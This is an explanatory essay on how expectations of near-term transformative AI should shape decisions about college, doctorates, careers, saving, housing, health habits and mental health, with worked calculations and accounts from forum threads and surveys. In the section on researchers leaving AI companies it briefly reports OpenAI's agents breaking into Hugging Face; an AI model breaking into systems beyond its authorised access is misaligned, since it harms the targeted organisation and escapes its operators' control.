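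*Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compares people who started with the same risk of Huntington's disease but differed in whether they turned out to have it, which they could learn from early symptoms or a genetic test. Because inheriting the disease is effectively random, family income and upbringing shouldn't differ much between the two groups. This makes the comparison far more convincing than one between sick and healthy people in general.

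People with the mutation completed less education and less job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was around 1.0, which means that a 10% shorter life expectancy goes with about 10% fewer people attending college. In an earlier version of the study, the elasticity for *completing* college was 0.40. Attendance and completion are different outcomes, but the gap is a reason not to rely too heavily on either number.

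The Huntington's finding can be applied very roughly to AI. Under a constant 10% risk of extinction per decade, a 20-year-old who would otherwise live to 80 has a life expectancy of about 64, a fifth lower. With an elasticity of 1.0, a fifth fewer people with that forecast would go to college. In the poll of voters described earlier, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. If the same share of young people believed this and reacted like people with the Huntington's mutation, enrolment would be about 5% lower. No such drop is visible in enrolment outside computer science, so young people who say they expect extinction either think it is a long way off or don't act on it.

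The comparison with Huntington's has limits. A genetic test for the disease is close to certain, while experts disagree enormously about AI. Early symptoms can include trouble concentrating, which might make study harder regardless of how long a person expects to live. Huntington's also doesn't change the job market, so a degree keeps its value for as long as the person can work. The study is therefore evidence about how people respond to a shorter life, but not about how students respond to the threat of automation, which matters more to the value of a degree.

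### Taking leave instead of dropping out

Clymer began with a gap year, which kept his place at Columbia open while he tried the alternative. Many American universities allow this, though the length of leave and the conditions for returning vary. A student should first check how leave would affect scholarships, loans and visas.

In the example, a year of leave costs the student about $20,000, because they work for a year at the lower wage and graduate a year later. Suppose that in return they learn by the end of the year whether the premium will last for 40 years or only for the four years after they were due to graduate. Ignoring catastrophe and interest, a student who returns only after good news avoids a $20,000 loss if the news is bad and gives up $20,000 if it is good. Taking leave is then better than carrying on only if bad news is more likely than good.

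Taking leave is much easier to justify than dropping out for good. The student can do the same job in the meantime, and keeping the place open usually costs little. Someone who is 90% sure that the degree's earnings premium will vanish still has, by their own estimate, a 10% chance of going back to a degree worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Forecasts have often changed direction, so a student who takes a year off to see what happens could come back as unsure as before. Returning also gets harder once a person has a salary, a flat and friends somewhere else.

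### Doctorates and medical training

The longer the training, the more its value depends on the present job market lasting. An American doctorate often takes five years or more. Universities usually pay science students a stipend, so the main cost is the higher salary they could have earned elsewhere. If a student gives up $40,000 a year for five years, and the doctorate then adds $20,000 a year to their salary, they need ten years of higher pay after graduation to break even, or 15 years from the start, before allowing for any catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's dates would leave too little time for that, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 leaves enough.

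A doctorate has advantages not included in the arithmetic. Students start doing research early, so those who want to do research, including on AI risk, can begin that work before they graduate. Many American programmes also let students leave with a master's degree after a year or two, which limits the loss if the forecast gets worse.

Graduate enrolment in computer science fell by 27.1% in two years, according to Rembert, more steeply than undergraduate enrolment. The fall should not all be attributed to AI, because foreign students are a large part of these programmes, and the number of new foreign students in the United States fell by 17% in autumn 2025 as the government tightened immigration policy.

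Medical training takes even longer, but the reward is much larger. Suppose medical school costs $100,000 a year for four years in tuition and lost wages. The new doctor then spends four years in residency, which is paid hospital training, at about the salary they could have earned elsewhere. After that they earn an extra $150,000 a year for 30 years. At a 50% risk of catastrophe per decade, this premium is worth about $1.1 million on average, against an expected cost of about $350,000, so even a high risk of extinction doesn't make medical school a bad investment. But the premium covers the cost only if it lasts until about 13 years after the start of medical school, so someone who expects AI to replace doctors within ten years would expect to lose money by enrolling.

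Doctors may keep their income for some time after AI can match their judgment, since the law generally requires a licensed person to prescribe drugs or perform surgery, and patients may want a human doctor anyway. Both would make a medical degree safer than one in computer science. The decision also depends on how far along a person is. A resident in the final year has already put in nearly all the time and money the training takes and is about to receive the higher salary, so a forecast that ought to deter an applicant is still a poor reason for the resident to quit.

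## Should short timelines change a person's career?

Short timelines give people three reasons to change jobs: to make a catastrophe less likely, to earn as much as they can while wages last, and to move into work that AI will take over later than their present job. These reasons often favour different jobs. A programmer who joins an AI safety nonprofit may help to lower the risk of catastrophe, but will probably earn less than at a technology company and may be easier for AI to replace than a nurse.

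Much of the advice on careers and AI timelines comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd published a careers book in May 2026 and said in an interview that month that his advice depends on timelines. He thinks AI companies might automate their own research within a couple of years, with AGI following between 2028 and 2030. He also thinks bottlenecks such as the supply of computing power might delay AGI to the early 2030s, or progress could stall for several decades. He thinks most people shouldn't act as if nothing beyond the next three years matters.

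### Working to lower the risk

Todd has seen many people move into work on AI risk within months. He suggests a short course on the main problems and organisations, followed by conversations with people in the field about what would make them hire a newcomer in three months' time. He then suggests applying for as many jobs and fellowships as possible, ideally with a finished project to show employers.

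Many of these jobs aren't technical. When 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations it considers effective, many said they lacked people for management, accounting and hiring. Todd also sees a big need for people in communications and government. Those who can't change jobs can donate instead. His example is METR, which had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the following quarter.

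He admits that many of the jobs attract a lot of applicants for each place, but he doesn't estimate how many people try to switch and fail. He thinks someone who gets no offers should spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere and then try again. The risk of getting no offers is a good reason not to resign before applying, since a person can take a course and send out applications while still employed.

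### Earning while wages last

Todd advises people who mainly care about income not to leave a threatened job too early. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* (June 2025) argues that AI lowers the value of skills it has and raises the value of skills it lacks, because the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. Average wages should therefore rise before they fall.

Todd's main historical example is the bank teller. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a branch needed. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more, and the total number of tellers rose for another 20 years. It fell only once customers started banking on their phones. Radiologists have also done well, despite years of predictions that AI would replace them. Todd says they spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and that their numbers have grown in the United States, where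 they earn around $500,000 a year.

These two cases are poor evidence of how often predictions of job losses fail, because both were chosen from predictions that failed or came true very late. In each case, the machine could do only part of the job. Licensing and long training also protect radiologists, but not copywriters, from competition.

Workers may also get little warning. Suppose AI can do 0.5% of a job this year and the share grows eightfold every year, the fastest rate Todd mentions. AI can then do 4% of the job next year, 32% the year after, and all of it a year later. A worker who ignores AI until it can do 4% of the job has about a year and a half before it can do all of it. If the share only doubles each year, the worker has more than four and a half years.

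Todd also describes an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, in which AI goes from doing 10% of tasks in 2026 to all of them in the early 2030s. Wages rise tenfold and keep rising for a while after AI can do everything, because companies need time to put it to use. Then wages crash. If AI never gets beyond 99% of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely as everyone moves to the remaining 1%. Todd doesn't know which outcome is more likely, and nobody could use wage figures to tell them apart until quite late.

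Todd expects companies to cut routine office work first, and perhaps junior staff, while managers who oversee AI agents earn more. He thinks physical and service jobs will last longest. Computer science graduates have had trouble finding work, which fits this forecast, but the trouble goes back to at least 2024, when AI could do much less programming, so AI is probably not the only cause. Mowshowitz pointed out in 2023 that all the earlier predictions about which jobs would disappear seemed to have been wrong. He advised people to consider AI when choosing a new career but not to abandon their current job just yet.

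### Should an office worker learn a trade?

Todd doesn't think a student who could become a consultant should train as a plumber instead. Consultants earn a lot more than plumbers now, and it could take a long time for the gap to close. He would steer that student towards office work that is harder for AI to do, such as management or jobs that depend on social skills. He thinks only someone who was already undecided between college and a trade now has a stronger reason to choose the trade.

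The same reasoning applies to people who already have an office job. Suppose a worker earns $100,000 a year and could retrain as an electrician, earning $30,000 a year during two years of training and $65,000 a year afterward. If the training time and pay don't change, a worker who stays in the office for four more years and then retrains ends up $140,000 ahead of one who retrains now.

The risk in waiting is that many other office workers may want to become electricians at the same time. But even if latecomers earn $10,000 a year less, a worker who retrained early would not catch up with one who waited until 20 years from now. Anyone who expects robots to do electrical work before then would earn more by keeping the office job as long as it lasts.

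How crowded a trade gets depends on how hard it is to learn. Electricians who work on data centres in Virginia have already had large pay rises, Todd says, because their skills take a long time to learn. Waiting tables at an expensive restaurant is also hard to automate, but people who lose other jobs could take it up fairly easily, which would hold wages down.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Todd, asked whether the research and engineering jobs he recommends for lowering the risk are the ones AI will take first. Todd replied that such work becomes more valuable until AI can do practically all of it. Engineers who supervise several AI agents say they are busier than before, because someone has to review all the code. They could later move to jobs in which customers want a human.

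Todd also doubts that people need to find work that will survive for 40 years, because by then either an AI catastrophe will have happened or society will probably be 100 or 1,000 times richer and meet everyone's material needs. This argument leaves out a future dominated by capital, in which someone without wages or savings could be poor in a very rich world. Todd thinks that would require a huge rise in inequality and no redistribution at all. A person who considers this future likely has a good reason to take the best-paid job available now, provided they save much of the money.

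### Act now or train first?

People who want to lower the risk have to decide whether to start with the skills they have or acquire better ones first. Suppose someone can do one unit of useful work a year, or two a year after three years of training, and nothing they do will make a difference after a date T years away. Starting now yields T units and training first yields 2(T − 3), so training first yields more if T is greater than 6.

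| Years until the decisive date | Start now | Train first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 15 | 15 | 24 |
| Equal chances of 4 and 15 | 9.5 on average | 13 on average |

Starting now is better in half the cases in the bottom row, but training is better on average because it gains nine units if the date is late and loses only two if it is early. Starting now would be better on average only if the person were more than 82% sure of the early date.

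Moving the early date closer changes the decision little. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts will arrive before 2028, about a year away. Someone who treats that as the decisive date, with 15 years as the alternative, should start now only if they put the chance of the early date above 90%.

More generally, training that takes d years and multiplies output by m is worthwhile if

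T > m·d / (m − 1)

A three-month course that doubles someone's output is worthwhile if the decisive date is more than six months away. Todd thinks somebody who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. With a multiplier of 10, those ten years are worthwhile if the decisive date is more than about 11 years away. With a multiplier of 100, the threshold is still just over ten years, because the training doesn't help until it is finished.

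The result can change if work is worth more when AI comes early. Some people told Todd that short timelines are the most dangerous because the world will have had the least time to prepare and few people will be working on the problem. In the example with equal chances of 4 and 15 years, starting now is better if each unit of work is worth more than 4.5 times as much in the early case. That multiple is large, but not absurd for someone who thinks plenty of others would deal with the danger if AI came late.

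AI can also make the training useless. Suppose the late date is still 15 years away, but the training is useful for only some of that time before AI brings the trained person's output back down to one unit a year. Training then beats starting now on average only if it stays useful for more than 5 years. London's taxi drivers show how this can happen. They used to have to memorise the city's streets, but now anyone with a car can log into Uber. According to Todd, three times as many people now work as drivers, and they earn about 20% less.

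Todd argues that a person's ability to help rises over time, while the value of each hour of help falls as more people notice the problem. Todd's rule is to aim for the year when the two curves cross, though strictly the best year is the one when ability multiplied by the value of an hour is highest. If the value of an hour falls by 10% a year, a graduate whose ability grows by 30% a year should keep training, while an experienced official whose ability grows by 3% should get to work. Todd therefore tells younger people to focus on somewhat longer timelines and established people to focus on short ones.

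People learn while they work, which strengthens the case for starting now. Todd says that many of those who moved into AI safety around 2015 or 2016 now hold senior positions in nonprofits, research teams and governments, and he almost wishes he had joined them. However, people who moved and then gave up are harder to notice.

### Is AI an emergency?

Some people go further than changing jobs and put most of their life on hold. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Anna Salamon tried to work out when that is sensible. She had been trying to get people involved in AI safety since about 2008, and several of them had told her they were suspending parts of normal life because AI was an emergency.

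Her answer depends on how long the emergency lasts and how well people know what to do about it. Someone with an urgent task for the next five hours may be right to skip sleep, but someone with an urgent task for the next year will get more done by sleeping normally. A person who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly what they would gain by working long hours at a mind-numbing job. Without such knowledge, people should mostly keep up the things that make them generally capable, because they can't tell which of these they will need.

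Salamon wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period was only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. She put more weight on her belief that nobody had a good understanding of how to make AI safe. So she wanted people to keep learning science and engineering, to practise finishing projects of any kind, and to hold on to friendships, serious hobbies and plans for a family. She would happily see them drop the habits and supposed obligations that people collect by accident. She also thought it made no sense to burn out over a random machine learning internship because of AI risk.

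Timelines are shorter now than in 2022, but the lack of a map is still a problem. In September 2026 Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that the company has no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Even so, Salamon's argument only holds if there is some time left. If the decisive date is a year away, a person who starts learning physics today won't be able to use much of it, even if everyone's map is poor.

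One reader asked Salamon how an hour spent on Egyptology or motorcycle repair could help more with AI risk than an hour spent thinking about AI risk. She never really explained how it could. Her best evidence is her own experience. Around 2016 she wanted a child but decided to wait, because she thought timelines were short and she could contribute to AI safety. Friends who checked on her a few years later mostly thought she was fine. She later concluded that the decision had contributed to a kind of "bleached out depression" in which she found it hard to care about anything, including the work. This is one person's explanation of her own low mood, but it shows how a sacrifice made for the work could damage it.

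Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suggested, without much confidence, that a lot of burnout might be optimal. Some people are good enough for an alignment job if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. If such a person tries 60 hours, burns out and leaves the field for good, the attempt may still have been worthwhile, especially if many more people will want to do the work later.

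Whether working intensely produces more hours than working steadily depends on how long the work matters. Someone who works 60 hours a week for two years and then quits puts in as many hours as someone who works 35 hours a week for about three years and five months. If the work matters for less time than that, the first person puts in more hours. If it matters for ten years, the second puts in nearly three times as many, provided they can stay employed that long.

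Salamon agreed that Shlegeris would be right if a single engineering project decided everything and each person mattered for only a year or two, but she saw no such project. A person who just misses the hiring bar at one organisation can do something useful elsewhere, and the organisation loses only the difference between that person and the next candidate. She also thought the field was still confused and needed people with enough spare attention to notice when a project was pointless. In 2009 she had told herself that she needed to work hard for only five years, maybe ten, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort, but thirteen years later she still thought she mattered.

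Rob Bensinger liked the essay but objected to treating AI as separate from ordinary life, since people who want their children to grow up have a personal reason to prevent a catastrophe. He thought many readers needed the opposite advice because they ask too little of themselves. Salamon agreed that many people underestimate what they can do, and suspected that they are often the people who burn out.

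### Could joining an AI company make things worse?

AI companies employ many of the people who study how to make AI safe, so someone who wants to help may apply to one. Mowshowitz warned that people who go into AI to help end up, by default, working mainly on making it more capable, and so make the situation worse. He told readers to watch for signs that they were fooling themselves.

The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises against joining a leading AI company. It argues that no company has explained a workable way to align AI smarter than humans, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much, even one who resists the company's incentives. A researcher who did discover something important might have signed an agreement not to share it. The companies also spend most of their resources on making AI work rather than on making it safe.

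80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* takes a more favourable view of such jobs. It describes them as an important option because some could do a lot to reduce the risk and many are good for a person's career. But it also says that people could do substantial harm in these jobs and should probably avoid certain roles.

This answers the objection only for some jobs. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour can help even if the company as a whole is reckless. Someone who takes a job making models more powerful, in the hope of gaining influence later, does harm from the start and may never get to do anything useful.

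People sometimes defend taking a job that speeds up AI by saying the company would otherwise hire someone else. If the other candidate is just as good, taking the job adds little to the danger. But the same reasoning reduces the benefit of taking a safety job, since another applicant might have done it nearly as well. To be consistent, anyone who counts the full value of their safety work should also count the full harm of work that speeds up AI.

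### Two people who left

Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, so leaving or speaking out can cost them money. Daniel Kokotajlo, now known for the AI Futures Project's forecasts, joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. He hoped the company would behave more responsibly as AGI got closer, but he gradually lost trust in its leaders and resigned in 2024.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he risked by refusing at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo guessed that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He didn't yet know what he would want to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to be free to say it. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

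Kokotajlo may not have lost the money in the end. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports Altman saying that OpenAI had never used the clause that let it cancel a former employee's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the clause. OpenAI also said it wouldn't take equity from people who refused to sign an exit agreement. But Kokotajlo had to decide before any of this came out. He later signed an open letter asking for protection for AI company employees who warn the public about risks.

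Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Nobody has published what that equity was worth. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he was risking less financially than Kokotajlo did.

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years at the two companies on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, he found the company's safety efforts sincere. But he now thinks no company can build AGI responsibly unless governments step in or the whole industry slows down. He fears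 things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. But he worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

Coxon's resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, also criticises the usual reason for staying. He says people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to build advanced AI first. Coxon thinks joining the race on those grounds should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He believes an agreement between American companies is a better path, and that incidents such as OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI company Hugging Face in July have made one more feasible. He urged other researchers to use this opportunity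 to demand different conditions.

According to Stanciuc, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, but Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic. Both men could be right about their own careers. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by leaving he stopped adding to a danger he took seriously. Hubinger works to make those models safer, and the company would keep building them if he resigned.

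## How far ahead do people with short timelines plan, and how does it affect daily life?

One man spends two-thirds of his time in San Francisco for his career while his wife and child live in Boston. If he still had the 30-year timeline he had in 2019, he would probably be looking to settle in Boston, even if it made him less productive. He wrote this in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a thread on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists. Most replies seem to predate GPT-4's release in March 2023, since one commenter asks whether it has changed anything.

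A similar thread, *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, ran on LessWrong, a rationality forum whose members have worried about AI for many years. The people who answered include programmers, a young doctor in India and a retired IT manager of nearly seventy. People whose lives hadn't changed had less reason to reply. The respondents' worries are also unusual even among people who know a lot about AI. Only 3% of the AI researchers in a British survey worried most about existential risk, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The threads therefore show what some people have done and why, but not how common any of it is.

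### How far ahead?

Nikola Jurković, the Harvard alumnus who told Forbes that college uses up part of a short career, once looked at his only pair of winter boots and thought he would probably never buy another. Jurković, in *Mourning a life without AI*, also lists property, a new car, a long education and a retirement plan as choices that assume the world will stay much as it is for at least a decade. (He admits that he lives somewhere warm.)

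The car doesn't really belong on that list, because someone who buys one and dies five years later has still driven it for five years. A student who dies five years into a six-year degree never uses the qualification.

Jurković thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years. A commenter on the EA Forum who had gone from expecting another 50 years of life to expecting about 20 said that 20 years still felt like "a really long time in the future". The Indian doctor plans about ten years ahead and won't start specialist training that takes longer.

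Another LessWrong commenter thought that someone whose timeline runs from 10 to 200 years, with a peak at 20, shouldn't do anything particularly weird yet. The commenter's advice was to watch for strong signs that AI is five to ten years away, and only then stop saving for the long term and start enjoying the money. The plan is sensible if the signs come that early, but the commenter admitted having no great indicators.

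### Spending sooner

One person in the EA Forum thread used to aim to save 70% of their income and is now happy with 30 to 50%. They think transformative AI might well arrive within ten years, and find it hard to imagine that their savings rate would matter if it did. Their spending has roughly doubled, but they still save far more than most households.

A programmer on LessWrong who made large sacrifices through their twenties so they could retire early now spends more. But they had also taken time off during the pandemic and found that not working didn't suit them, which would have been a good reason to change the plan anyway.

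Sharon and Anton Korinek paid for their expensive holiday in 2023 partly with money they aren't saving for college for their children, who were then 8 and 6. Sharon told Marketplace that she is usually frugal and has had many arguments about not saving for college. She used to do the work of a chief financial officer for private companies, and hasn't gone back to an office job because she doesn't see the point.

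The Korineks' forecast is a good reason not to put money into a college savings account. It is a weaker reason to spend the money, because children who can't find paid work may need their parents' savings more than graduates would. Spending it makes more sense if the Korineks expect AI to make everyone rich, or if they already have plenty of money. If they are wrong about college, the first bill will come in about 2033, when $10,000 invested in 2023 at 5% a year would have grown to about $16,000.

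### What belongs on a bucket list?

An EA Forum commenter wants to visit some famous climbing crags "while I still can". Someone on LessWrong was planning a trip to Thailand that they had always put off, though they thought timelines had only somewhat influenced the decision. The programmer who gave up on early retirement had started writing short stories, expecting human writers to be obsolete very soon.

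Whether it makes sense to hurry depends on which future a person expects and on what they would give up. Suppose someone can afford one thing this year. They can take a trip that will still be possible later, or do something that is only possible now, such as spending the summer with a dying grandparent. The trip is worth V to them, the summer is worth W, and r is the chance that they will be able to take the trip later. If they choose the summer, they get W now and rV later on average, so the trip should come first only if

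V > W / (1 − r)

The trip has to be worth more than twice as much as the summer if r is 50%, and more than ten times as much if r is 90%.

Catastrophe lowers r, which favours taking the trip now. Abundance raises r, because travel would cost almost nothing and better medicine might keep a sixty-year-old fit enough to climb. Someone who expects abundance should therefore start with things that will be harder to get later. That means writing the short stories before climbing the crags, because the rock will still be there in 2045 but readers may have lost interest in human fiction.

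The answer is different if the money for the trip would otherwise go into savings. Then catastrophe and abundance are both reasons to go now, because savings matter only in the other two futures.

### Houses and countries

Jurković considers buying property a bet that the coming decade will be stable. A LessWrong commenter instead suggested taking out a mortgage or other loan, because a friendly superintelligence might somehow eliminate the debt, but added that this was not financial advice.

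Expecting a catastrophe is a weaker reason not to buy a house than it seems, because the buyer lives in the house in the meantime. In the first ten years of a 30-year, $400,000 mortgage at 6.5%, the buyer pays about $303,000. About $61,000 of this repays the loan, and the rest is interest, which, like rent, is a charge for using something that belongs to someone else. A buyer who dies after ten years has wasted the $61,000 and the deposit, but would have had to pay for housing anyway.

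The bigger danger is that the buyer survives, loses their wages to AI and still owes the money. The bank can then take the house. A large loan is therefore reasonable for someone who expects catastrophe or abundance, but terrible for someone who expects a future dominated by capital, in which owning a house outright would be very useful.

The Indian doctor worries less about his house than about India, which he fears will be unable to support its people once automation makes their cheap labour worthless. He hopes to become a citizen of a richer country within seven years. He considers a long period of mass unemployment less likely than not, but he plans for it because it is the outcome in which moving abroad would help him. Moving wouldn't save him from a hostile AI, and he wouldn't need to move if AI fixed everything.

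The man who works in San Francisco isn't protecting himself in this way. Over five years, his arrangement would keep him away from his child for more than three. The sacrifice is worthwhile only if his work makes a difference and couldn't have waited. If his timeline is right but his work makes no difference, he will have given up some of their last time together, and if his timeline is wrong, he will have missed much of a childhood for work that was less urgent than he thought.

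### Health habits that take decades to pay off

A 34-year-old in the EA Forum thread stopped buying NMN, a supplement people take to try to slow ageing, because any effect would take decades to notice. NMN was easy to give up, since no trial has shown that it makes people live longer. Another commenter cares as much about longevity as before, partly because AI development might slow down.

The person planning the trip to Thailand also grinds their teeth. They could wear a mouth guard, which they find uncomfortable, or accept problems with their jaw and enamel later on. Short timelines probably tipped them towards going without. But they said the problems had already started, so the damage was not decades away. One reader suggested a device worn every night for a week and then only once every week or two, which seems better than leaving the grinding untreated because of short timelines.

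A health benefit 30 years away keeps 73% of its value at a 10% risk of catastrophe per decade, but only 12.5% at a 50% risk. But many healthy habits have benefits within weeks. The teeth grinder tried caring less about unhealthy food and found that how it made them feel was reason enough not to eat too much of it.

They also stopped worrying about dying in a car crash or from Covid, because they now put less value on the life they would lose. Somebody who thinks abundance is possible should draw the opposite conclusion. Jurković thinks there is some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years, and anyone who dies in a crash next year would miss it. One reader of *Mourning a life without AI* has told their parents to take better care of their health, presumably so that they live to benefit from AI's medical advances.

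### Like a terminal diagnosis

One person in the EA Forum thread shortened their timeline by about 20 years within a few months. They compared this to a terminal diagnosis, but with added uncertainty and the difficulty of suffering in relative isolation. They sought counselling and took antidepressants, which helped. They still saved for retirement, but they spent more freely, threw more parties with loved ones and donated only to work that reduces existential risk. They were also moving their career into AI.

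Another commenter compared their near-term outlook to a cancer diagnosis, somewhere between prostate and colorectal, by which they meant probably survivable but hard to ignore. In this analogy, everyone else in the world had the same disease, and almost nobody would believe the diagnosis. The commenter's insomnia got worse for several months, and then the fear mostly became abstract again.

People also feel very differently about similar odds. The commenter who found 20 years a long time would accept a 90% chance of dying in 20 years in return for a 10% chance of living in utopia forever. Jurković would be very scared to press a button that gave him a 60% chance of death and a 15% chance of utopia, even though he thinks the bet is extremely good on average. However, the button might kill Jurković today, whereas the commenter would get another 20 years first.

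Short timelines made a few people feel better. One LessWrong commenter wrote that short timelines "did wonders for my mental health", because they preferred everyone dying together suddenly to a slow decline. Others asked out people they had crushes on or got back together with former partners.

### What psychology predicts

The psychologist Laura Carstensen's *socioemotional selectivity theory* predicts some of this behaviour. According to the theory, people who think they have plenty of time put effort into things that may be useful later, such as learning and meeting new people. People who think their time is short care more about what is emotionally meaningful now, especially close friends and family. Older people usually do the latter, which Carstensen attributes to having less time left.

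In *Choosing Social Partners* (1990), Barbara Fredrickson and Carstensen asked people whether they would rather spend a free half hour with a close relative, the author of a book they had just read, or a new acquaintance with whom they seemed to have a lot in common. Older people tended to choose the relative. Younger people had no such preference, but they also tended to choose the relative when they imagined they were about to move across the country alone.

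Helene Fung, Carstensen and Amy Lutz tried the reverse in 1999. They asked older people to imagine a medical advance that would give them 20 more years of life, and the preference for relatives disappeared. They also found that shortly before Britain handed Hong Kong over to China in 1997, young people there made choices like those of older people.

Illness seems to have a similar effect. In 1998, Carstensen and Fredrickson compared men of similar age who didn't have HIV, had HIV without symptoms, or had HIV with symptoms. When thinking about other people, the men with symptoms focused more on how they expected to feel around them, as old people do.

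The parties fit the theory well, and so does Joshua Clymer, the student who left Columbia. He told Marketplace he felt as if a doctor had given him a diagnosis, and he wanted to be able to go home and hug his parents. The man who works far from his family does the opposite of what the theory predicts, perhaps because he thinks there is still time to change the outcome, whereas a dying patient usually can't do much about the disease by working harder.

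An AI catastrophe would also leave no survivors to say goodbye to or provide for, and it has no agreed date. The SARS epidemic of 2003 is a closer comparison, since all of Hong Kong faced a deadly threat without knowing how it would end. Fung and Carstensen reported in 2006 that young people there gave more weight to emotionally meaningful goals during the outbreak. But the outbreak lasted only months, so it can't show whether people would keep those priorities through ten or twenty years of waiting.

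The theory doesn't guarantee that people will feel better, either. Daniel Grühn and colleagues found in 2016 that people who saw their future as limited tended to report lower well-being.

### How common is the distress?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have separately measured distress about human extinction from AI in a representative sample. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, treats fear for humanity's survival as one of five kinds of anxiety about AI. It suggests that low tolerance of uncertainty, media stories and experts' warnings can make this fear worse.

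*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of 402 Americans by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. Most of them disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Lonelier and more neurotic people tended to view AI's effects less favourably, but the study can't show whether loneliness causes this. It measured opinions rather than distress, and because the researchers collected the answers in June 2023, it is a poor guide to how people feel now.

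A newer survey asked about distress directly, though not only in people who work on AI. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, discussed it with the 80,000 Hours podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in June 2026. His team had surveyed 80 people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes they consider important. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* gives the results:

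| Problem | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Trouble leaving work behind at the end of the day | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Feeling anxious or worried | 54% |
| Feeling lonely or isolated | 32% |
| Feeling hopeless or depressed | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median person reported six problems, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. The respondents were self-selected, and people with problems may have been more willing to take part. Fear of death, the item closest to fear of extinction, was much less common than trouble switching off from work.

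A commenter thought these people might just have the usual problems of ambitious young researchers, and used a chatbot to find figures for comparison. In one survey of early-career academics, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Another commenter replied that academics have bad pay and little job security, while AI safety is well funded, so similar distress in both fields suggests that working on extinction risk is itself distressing.

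But many jobs in AI safety are insecure too, and people often go from one fellowship of a few months to the next. The training programme MATS followed up with 18 people five months after an extended fellowship and found that three were unemployed. Fear of extinction may still be a cause of the distress, but a permanent contract would probably ease it for some of these people.

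## How should a person plan when the forecast may be wrong?

Someone who thinks AI will probably end the world within ten years still has to decide what to do about the chance that it won't. The usual advice is to *hedge*, which means accepting a somewhat worse life if the forecast is right to lose less if it is wrong. For example, a person who expects catastrophe might still pay into a pension. People recommend hedging for several unrelated reasons, some much better than others.

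### Is a normal life still worth preparing for?

Mowshowitz thinks AGI is very likely to wipe out everything of value if it arrives reasonably soon. But in 2023 he told his readers that "Normal Life is Worth Living", even for someone with a very high p(doom).

Mowshowitz's simplest reason is that a normal future could still happen. He thought AI might run out of training data and stop improving, or regulation might keep it out of most of the economy. This reason has weakened since 2023. One reader wanted to send the essay to somebody newly frightened of AI, but found the opening out of date. The reader thought a stall was now less likely than world leaders agreeing on a halfway sensible solution. Mowshowitz now puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only somewhat below 50%.

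He also thinks that people who aren't ready for a normal future will be stressed about it today. If he is right, preparing for that future helps even if it never comes. But this is a guess about psychology, and it depends on the person. Kaufman and his wife have stopped paying into their retirement accounts, but they have about $1 million, so they have little reason to worry. Someone with no savings and a large credit card bill has more reason to worry.

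Some people also can't follow the advice to prepare for a normal future, and hearing it may not calm them much. *Feelings about the end of the world* describes someone who struggles to make ordinary decisions about the future because they can no longer picture the options. They used to know roughly what being a parent would look like at each stage of a child's life, but no longer do.

Mowshowitz's third reason is that living for the moment soon feels empty. He thinks it can be fun for a day or a month, perhaps even a year, but that anyone who tries it for longer will struggle to pay the bills. That is a good argument against a spending spree, but few people with short timelines propose one. The forum commenter whose spending doubled still saves 30 to 50% of their income, and Mowshowitz himself recommends doing the most important things on a bucket list early.

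Some people can hedge against a wrong forecast without sacrifice, because they want a normal life anyway. In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, the writer intends to carry on as normal "because normal is more than enough for me", though short timelines have also shaken them out of certain malaises.

Mowshowitz also argues that people find it hard to admit a mistake when the consequences seem too dire. A person who has spent all their savings because they expected the world to end has a strong motive to ignore evidence that it will last.

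### Do the extreme futures cancel out?

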